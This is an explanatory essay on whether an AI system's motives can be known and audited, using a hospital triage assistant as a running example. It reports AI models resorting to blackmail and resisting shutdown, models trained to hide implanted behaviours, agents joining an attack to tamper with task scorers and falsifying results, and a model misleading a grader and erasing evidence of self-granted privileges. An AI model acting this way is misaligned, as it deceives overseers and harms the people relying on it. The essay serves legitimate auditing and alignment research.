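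One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade never claimed otherwise. People still disagree about how reassuring that is. Critics of the Google DeepMind study argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, so a model that resists to finish its maths is already reasoning in the dangerous way. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that the source of the goal matters. If the model gets its goals from instructions, a developer can override them with another instruction, but that may not work on a model with a lasting goal of its own.

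One version of Anthropic's blackmail tests was meant to separate self-preservation from loyalty to a goal. The email agent had no conflict with the company, and the emails said that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities. An agent that cared only about its work would have no reason to prevent the replacement, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Their reasoning suggested that some distrusted the claim about the replacement, some invented rules that permitted self-preservation, and some treated survival as important. Anthropic suspected a combination of these causes. The distrust weakens the test, which depended on the models believing the emails.

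### Judging people by their conduct

A nurse's colleagues judge her motives by what she says and does, and they usually judge well enough. Nobody inspects her brain before letting her work in a hospital, so it may seem unfair to demand more evidence about a machine's motives.

Snoswell and colleagues make a similar argument about competence. They think people should seek reasonableness from language models, as they do from one another, rather than agreement on every moral question. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People can then predict what it will do and take precautions. But Snoswell and colleagues also require the agent's justifications to be true accounts of its reasons, and no paper in their survey had tested whether they were.

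A nurse's conduct is good evidence of her motives partly because her colleagues already know a great deal about people. They know that nurses get tired, feel pity and worry about their jobs, so they have fairly few motives to consider. They also see her when she is busy, when being kind requires some sacrifice, and when she thinks nobody important is watching. A language model might have motives that nobody has thought to consider, and most of the evidence about its morals consists of answers that required no sacrifice.

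Moral tests are weak evidence of a system's motive when training has selected the system for its answers. If a hospital interviewed 10,000 applicants and hired the one whose answers the panel liked best, it would learn that she was good at interviews. She might also be kind, but her answers would be poor evidence of it, because the panel chose her for them. Training repeats a similar selection many times, so more approved answers to similar questions do little to show the system's motive.

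People also learn to give approved answers. Children get praise for saying the right thing, and job applicants practise their answers. Employers therefore check references and watch new staff at work, where that practice helps less. Evaluators of a trained system can similarly look at conduct that its training did not reward, or at cases where a good motive and a desire for approval would lead to different choices.

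A machine is easier than a person to test repeatedly. The Google DeepMind team could run the same model through the same scene 1,000 times, change a few sentences and run it 1,000 times more. A nurse who saw the same two patients that often would soon guess the purpose of the experiment. The model had no memory of other runs, although it could still have recognised any single run as a test.

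## Whether an audit can find a motive

A model that recognises a moral test may behave better than it would in use, and a record of its conduct will not show the difference. An *alignment audit* is an investigation of a trained model for behaviour or motives that its developer did not intend. Besides watching what the model does, auditors can ask it about itself, read its written reasoning, and examine its internal activity.

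Suppose the hospital's triage assistant leaves an unconscious man with no relatives until last. The hospital could ask it why, but would have to assume that the assistant can describe its own motive and will do so honestly. The hospital could also read the notes the assistant wrote before deciding, but they reveal the motive only if the decision depended on them. Finally, it could look at the assistant's *activations*, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state at each word it processes. Nobody rates a model on its activations, so training puts little pressure on them to look good. But someone has to interpret the numbers, and may do so incorrectly.

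### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is the easiest of these to read, but experiments suggest it may not be a full account of a model's decision, even though it often looks like one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. When researchers put a biased hint in the question, models followed the hint without mentioning it.

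Those experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic has since found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the model's written calculations kept reaching the right answer, such as 24, but the model kept answering 48. Anthropic suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems paired with wrong answers.

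Written reasoning is therefore better at raising a suspicion than at removing one. If the triage assistant writes that the family at the desk will probably complain, the hospital has a strong lead. But if it writes only about blood pressure, the risk of a complaint may still have determined its decision.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models withheld information from users who might harm animals, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic.

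Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two versions of the concealment training, this produced 56 models.

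The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write the model's standing instructions and talk to it, and in most versions of the experiment it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to conversation | Successful runs |
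|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In *text completion*, the agent gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. Both may get around training that taught the model to conceal something when it speaks as an assistant. The helper, a second language model, wrote many varied prompts at once, so the agent did not have to think of them.

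These are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools read or change its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. On average, the tools helped only with the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models given the same concealment training but trained on demonstrations, and they lowered success by more than three percentage points on models given the stronger concealment training.

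Models trained on demonstrations were much harder to audit than models trained on documents. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

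A likely reason is that documents used in training describe the model's behaviour, and an auditor can get the model to repeat that description, whereas a model trained on demonstrations may have the habit without a description to repeat. The hospital's assistant learned from demonstrations, in the form of 200 decisions, and nobody wrote a document saying that staff avoid complaints. Training it on documents about the intended objective would not necessarily help an auditor, who might only recover those documents. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model continued to praise the Charter after a few conflicting examples had taught it to choose the cheapest crew.

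The benchmark is also easier in some respects than a search for a motive. The agent only had to name a behaviour, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation went on, not explain it. Every model had a behaviour to find, so the scores do not measure how often the agent would report one that wasn't there. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, and a developer would have to work out which of them was right.

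### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools on a dozen models to see whether the tools' output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in this test did not always help the agent, and the researchers trace the reasons through records of the agent's runs.

Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

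A tool can also distract the agent using it. Petri's summaries came mostly from high-stakes sabotage scenarios, and agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without it. They did better on models that deferred to users who were wrong, identifying them in 41 runs, compared with 17 without Petri. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

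In other runs, the agent saw the right clue but missed its meaning. When given an impossible programming problem, one model wrote code that returned the expected test results and presented it as a solution. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into a small number of recognisable features, found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Checking whether a clue fits a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis.

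The sparse autoencoder did help with another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might get more out of all these tools.

### Putting activations into words

The white-box tools in AuditBench included *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor might give an oracle an activation and ask whether the model believes it is in a test. Oracles learn from activations for which researchers know the answer, usually because they put it in the model's instructions. On the model that was sceptical of regulation, oracles led the agent to the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

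Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction, and that the oracles confidently made things up. An oracle can use the wording of a question to make a plausible guess. If the hospital asks whether its assistant is worried about complaints, an oracle might say yes because the question mentions that worry.

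A *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs neither a question nor known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and each round of training works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record an activation, written *h*, at one word.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it, *z*, in four or five short passages.
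3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only *z* and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small one.

The score is the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

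$$1 - \frac{\text{average error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require *z* to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, with instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point. A further penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another's thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

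They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason. To win the auditing game, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward models. This game is closer than AuditBench to a search for a motive, because one explanation had to account for dozens of behaviours.

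According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

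The improvement is large, but the agents still failed in about six out of seven attempts. Agents that could search the documents the model had read often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no added advantage. The choice of layer (the stage of the network's processing from which the activation comes) also mattered. Output from autoencoders trained on a later layer included specific habits but never the idea of exploiting a reward model, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the motive. This model had also learned about the flaws from documents, which AuditBench found to be the easier case.

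### Whether the words are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions contain many false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the text contained nothing like it. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

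An auditor can catch a false claim about the text by rereading the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it might infer a motive that the activation does not contain.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training score cannot correct this, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose the verbaliser describes the triage assistant's state as "comparing an unconscious patient with a broken wrist; putting need first". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first half alone. If the second half were "avoiding a complaint" instead, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, regardless of which motive was real.

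In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested part of this argument on one publicly released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to score descriptions of activations. The true description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent description that changed a single claim only 60.2% of the time. This second test had 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The false claims were all about the text, which Denamganaï regards as the easiest case.

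A motive is a cause, and the method has made the least progress on questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small Qwen model a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then a final question with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether a description of its activations could show that the mark caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They cite another study which found that several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change what a model did. If that holds generally, the hospital would learn more by turning complaint recording off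 for a day than by reading descriptions of its assistant's activations.

Longer training is not a simple remedy either. Bazzani and Mossing found that it improved the reconstructions but made some kinds of information less likely to appear in the descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had more success with a different training signal, which rewards a description for the whole range of activations it fits. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of open models.

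Editing a description tests more directly whether its content affects the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the description of its activation at the end of the formula, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation at that point, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

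The edit changed the choice in the predicted direction, so the activation does influence the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this but doubt that it shows a belief about reward, because the edit might work much like a new instruction in the prompt. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

### Unspoken awareness of testing

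Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. In one run of a blackmail test in which an engineer planned to shut the model down, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never suggested in its written reasoning that the scene was artificial. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

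Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this more widely by taking 50 random words from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness of testing if the description at any of those words indicated such awareness. On a test of destructive behaviour while coding, Anthropic reports signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in conversations with real users who had agreed to share their data.

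Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards those it has when told it is in a test, and fell when they steered them the other way. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that registered only artificial wording or benchmark format would have changed in the same way. The checks show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but this may not be a belief about being watched.

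Even the weaker conclusion is troubling for anyone relying on moral tests. A model that treats artificial-looking requests differently could behave well in every test without recognizing that it is being tested.

The percentages are useful for comparing tests but should not be read as probabilities. On the blackmail test, the model's suspicion appeared more often in its written reasoning than in the descriptions. The researchers had sampled only 50 words from responses thousands of words long, but even descriptions taken right beside an open statement of suspicion did not include it. An auditor who read only the descriptions would have missed those cases.

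### Training a model to report its objective

Instead of interpreting a model's activations, auditors could train it to answer questions about itself honestly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model replied honestly.

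They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective. In one, it had to plan a trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. In another, it had to book flights only with American Airlines, although other airlines were far cheaper. They told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

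They scored the yes-or-no answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admits to):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The fine-tuned model averaged 0.98, the score a model would get if it admitted to 96 of 100 hidden objectives and never confessed falsely. The original GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0. Further questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original. Giving the model an innocent cover story to offer if it let something slip made no difference on three of the four tasks.

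The training worked only when the model learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. When the researchers trained it only to admit wrong answers that they had supplied, it no longer gave any details under questioning. Learning to give false answers also reduced how often the model obeyed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% of the time to 61%. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to obey the instruction to keep quiet, though the researchers doubt that this is the main cause.

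A larger limitation is that the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. If a manager had told the triage assistant to avoid complaints and keep this secret, the same training might well get the assistant to reveal it. But an assistant that had learned the objective from 200 decisions might be honest and still unable to state it. Li, Phuong and Tan make this point themselves.

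To study objectives that come from training, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a known behaviour into each of hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained a single add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. Auditors can attach it to a new copy whose behaviour they do not know. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare that with 53% for the next best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the advantage may be only one percentage point.

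The add-on often reports behaviours the model does not have, especially ones from the add-on's own training set. *WaXup* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the standard version quickly memorises the models it trains on.

Its most telling result came from a Llama model trained in the same way as the Haiku model that exploited reward models. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 habits with the add-on, compared with 2 without the add-on. None of the answers mentioned trying to score well with a reward model, so an auditor would have had a list of odd habits without an explanation of what connected them.

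### Motives nobody planted

Researchers can score an audit only if they know the right answer, usually because they planted the behaviour themselves. Success at finding planted behaviours may be weak evidence that an audit can find a motive that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activity, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a motive that developed gradually over all of training. A planted behaviour also has a short description, because someone wrote one to plant it. If the hospital's assistant has a mixture of habits, which is one of the families of motives that fit its training, there may be no short description for an auditor to find.

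Planted behaviours could be harder to find than accidental motives in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models to conceal the planted behaviours, which many of the models had disclosed when asked before that training. An accidental motive might come with no training in concealment. It could still be hard to find if it gave the system a reason to hide it, and this is the case auditors worry about most.

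Pre-release audits offer a partial reply, because they have found things that nobody planned. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before anything in the question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

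In another case, the audit helped researchers judge whether a model had planned to deceive a user. The user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that figure instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the features that contributed to an answer, confirmed that the model relied mainly on its earlier calculation.

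The more alarming findings have weaker support. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention an audit in which an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra privileges and then removed the evidence, which the descriptions characterised as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases the conduct was already suspicious, but the motive came from the descriptions, and no faulty training data was found to confirm it.

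These cases show that an audit can uncover an unplanned cause, at least when the auditors have strange behaviour to investigate. They all come from Anthropic's work on its own models. Because they are all successes, we can't tell from them how many motives the same audits missed.

Results from models with planted behaviours allow a rough estimate of how much an unsuccessful search should reduce suspicion. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its assistant has a hidden motive, or odds of 1 to 4. If an audit would find such a motive 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.42 and lowers the chance to about 9.5%. But the assistant learned from demonstrations, and the best tool in AuditBench succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained that way. At that rate, finding nothing lowers the chance from 20% to about 15%. Both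 calculations assume that an accidental motive is as easy to find as a planted behaviour.

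## Whether a motive must be known before a system is trusted

Suppose an audit finds nothing wrong with the hospital's triage assistant, and the hospital must decide whether to let it run triage alone at night. Until now, a doctor has checked every decision, but at night nobody would, so a patient it wrongly left until last could die before anyone noticed. The hospital still doesn't know whether the assistant pursues objective A (greatest need first) or objective B (avoid a recorded complaint).

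Some people think the hospital should wait until it knows the system's motive. Others think it may never know, and that it can manage without knowing if it stays doubtful and acts on its doubts.

### What ignorance of the motive costs

Without knowing the assistant's motive, the hospital would find it harder to predict what the assistant will do. If it knew that the assistant ranked patients by need, it could work out how the assistant would treat patients unlike any in the tests. Otherwise it has to hope that the night's patients resemble those in the tests. Even an assistant that passed all 3,000 tests could still fail in one decision in a thousand.

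OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in use. It concluded that developers should ask what outcome a series of actions leads towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. But developers can learn this way only where the harm from failures is tolerable, and a hospital can't let patients die to find out what its tests missed.

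The assistant would also be harder to correct if its motive were unknown. Suppose it puts an unconscious man with no relatives last in the queue, and he dies in the waiting room. The hospital retrains it on 50 cases in which unconscious patients go first, and it now handles such cases well. If it had been trying to avoid complaints, it may have learned only an exception for unconscious patients, and may still put a very sick man who speaks no English last. If it had instead treated the man's missing blood pressure reading as normal, the retraining would hide a fault that could affect any patient with a missing reading. These causes need different repairs, but the 50 cases could make either one seem fixed.

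Engineers often repair faults one at a time without finding a common cause, which is reasonable when each fault does little harm, but here each one could kill someone. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes.

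Finally, an inquest would try to establish why the man had to wait. The hospital could produce the assistant's notes, but they might not give the real reason. Without that reason, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the staff who made the original 200 decisions, the managers who chose them as examples, or the company that trained the assistant. In 2016, Abel and colleagues suggested that a system could explain itself by describing the consequences it predicted and how it valued them, but they knew of no algorithm that could put this into short, understandable words. Language models now do this easily, but the hospital would still need to know whether the explanation was true.

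### Reconstructing a motive afterwards

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand the program that scored their tasks, rather than to steal the answers.

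The investigators had to piece this together from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a post with the same title that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to their own tasks or resources the group could share. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other agents, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

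The agents' main reason rested partly on a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR understood that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. An investigator who looked only at the agents' actions might well have guessed that they were trying to get the answers.

METR had unusually good access, including the agents' original written reasoning, but its account is still uncertain. There was too much material for three people to read in six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The analysing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysing agents had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, the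 agents under investigation had falsified some of the recorded results, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

METR's conclusion covers the agents' reasons during the attack. The agreed scope did not include how training had produced those reasons, which OpenAI would need to know to correct them. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. Removing those tasks would be an obvious fix, but the agents might still be just as willing to trick a scorer the next time honest work failed.

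### Treating the right objective as unknown

Abel and colleagues propose a system that never assumes it knows the right objective. They treat the true ethical objective as a hidden fact about the world, like an illness that a doctor has to infer from symptoms. The system starts with a list of possible objectives and a probability for each. It gathers evidence from people's demonstrations, feedback or answers, and rates each plan by averaging over the list:

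$$\text{value of a plan} = \sum_i P(\text{objective } i) \times \text{value of the plan if objective } i \text{ is true}$$

A plan can include asking a question and then acting on the answer, so the system can calculate whether the question is worth asking. This kind of problem is formally called a *partially observable Markov decision process*.

The first example is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong. An agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be ethical. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical.

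| Plan | Value if baking is ethical | Value if killing is ethical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is the agent's best action, but the example is less reassuring than it looks because neither asking nor killing three people by mistake carries a penalty. If the penalty for asking were greater than 0.5, the agent would kill them without asking.

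Armstrong had considered an agent whose objective was a blend of possible objectives that changed as the agent learned. Such an agent might avoid a question if it expected the answer to leave it with a harder objective to satisfy. In Abel's version, the true objective stays the same whether or not the agent asks, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

In the second example, Burning Room, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether its owner values the robot above the object. If there is a fire, the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot, and the long route has a 5% chance of letting the fire destroy the object. Asking the owner carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire and take the short route if there isn't.

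The paper's printed figures do not quite support asking the owner. The long route is worth 5.7 whatever the owner prefers, and the short route is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object. If the robot thinks both preferences equally likely, asking is worth at most (5.7 + 6.5) / 2 − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the long route. However, the 5.7 seems to leave out the 10-point penalty for a burned object. Including it lowers the long route to 5.2 and asking to 5.35, so asking is slightly better if the robot hardly discounts later rewards. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could improve the decision by more than the question costs.

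Abel and colleagues say that an agent of this kind would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether they are wrong, because the experiments could be extremely harmful. This is right as long as the agent already gives enough probability to objectives under which the experiments are wrong. Finding the best plan exactly is also impractical for all but small problems, so a real system would need an approximation, and Abel and colleagues want approximations with a known limit on the error.

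### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function may forget something important. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and never thinks about lava, so her reward function gives no penalty for driving into lava.

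The robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that worked well where she tested it:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\,\beta \times (\text{average true reward it earns in testing})}$$

The number β is the robot's estimate of how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The tests contained no lava, so a true reward function that penalises lava heavily would explain Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores it or even rewards it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, even though Alice's formula seems to specify how to value it.

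The robot must also plan in a way that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step costs 1. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes nine. The robot thinks that the true value of crossing lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20:

| Route | Average value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, across lava | −5 | −25 |
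| Detour | −9 | −9 |

If the robot averaged over the possibilities, it would drive into the lava, because the good and bad ones cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the plan with the best worst case, so it takes the detour.

Alice's reward, designed for maps with no lava, was tested on simulated maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot sometimes drove into lava that the classifier had labelled as a target. The cautious robot had only the labels to reason from, which made it harder to work out what it should be uncertain about. The triage assistant could have the same problem if one network sorted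 patients into familiar categories before another part of the system decided how cautious to be.

In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during design and conflicting readings afterwards. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. Need and the risk of a complaint similarly matched in the hospital's 200 cases. When they conflict, the assistant may have no option that satisfies both, but planning for the worst case can still help. For example, leaving the unconscious man might carry a penalty of 100 under one reading of the hospital's wishes, while annoying the other man's family carries a penalty of 5 under the other. The cautious choice would then be to take the unconscious man first.

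That comparison works only if both losses are measured on the same scale, with the same zero point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the choice of zero point substantially affected their results. One option is to set the value of the robot's starting position to zero under every candidate reward function, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. That is sensible near lava, but in a waiting room it could mean that the robot fails to help a dying man.

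Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this.

### When to act and when to ask

The hospital can reason in the same way about the assistant itself. Consider one night when the unconscious man and the man with the broken wrist are both waiting. Letting the assistant decide is worth 1 if it pursues objective A, because the right man gets treatment at once. It is worth −100 if the assistant pursues objective B, because the unconscious man may die. If *p* is the probability of B, the average value is

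$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-100) = 1 - 101p$$

At a 10% chance of B, letting the assistant act has an expected value of −9.1. If the hospital counts only the drawback of waking a doctor, asking her is worth −0.1, and letting the assistant act is better only if the chance of B is below about 1.1%.

This understates the value of asking, because somebody treats a patient after the doctor answers. If she always picks the right man, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whatever the assistant's objective. Letting the assistant act is then better only if

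$$p < \frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{value of the right choice} - \text{value of the wrong one}} = \frac{0.1}{101} \approx 0.1\%$$

By the earlier estimate, an audit that found nothing would lower the chance of a hidden motive only from 20% to about 15%, which is not nearly low enough to let the doctor sleep. The hospital should therefore wake her, and it can decide this without knowing the motive. But it will have to keep waking her until it has much better evidence about what the assistant is aiming at.

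Asking can also do harm. If the doctor needs ten minutes to arrive and the man is choking, the harm from the delay might be 20 instead of 0.1. The threshold then rises to about 20%, and a hospital that put the chance of B at 15% should let the assistant decide. High stakes favour asking only when there is time for an answer. And if the assistant woke the doctor 60 times a night, she might start agreeing with it without looking at the patients.

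### An objective nobody listed

The calculation considers only A and B. Suppose the assistant instead pursues objective C, to make the choice that the reviewing doctor would praise. Tests that separate need from the risk of a complaint could almost rule out B, but not C. The calculation would then support letting the assistant act alone, although no doctor will review what it does at night.

Both proposals have the same weakness, since the agent can consider only the candidates it is given. In Cake or Death, the companion can answer only "cake" or "death", so the agent cannot learn that neither is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work well unless its candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

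The hospital could set aside some probability for objectives it has not thought of. If it reserved 1% and assumed they would be as harmful as B, the total would always be above the 0.1% threshold, and the hospital would always ask when asking was easy. This is safe, but the assistant could not work alone until the hospital found evidence against objectives that nobody had described.

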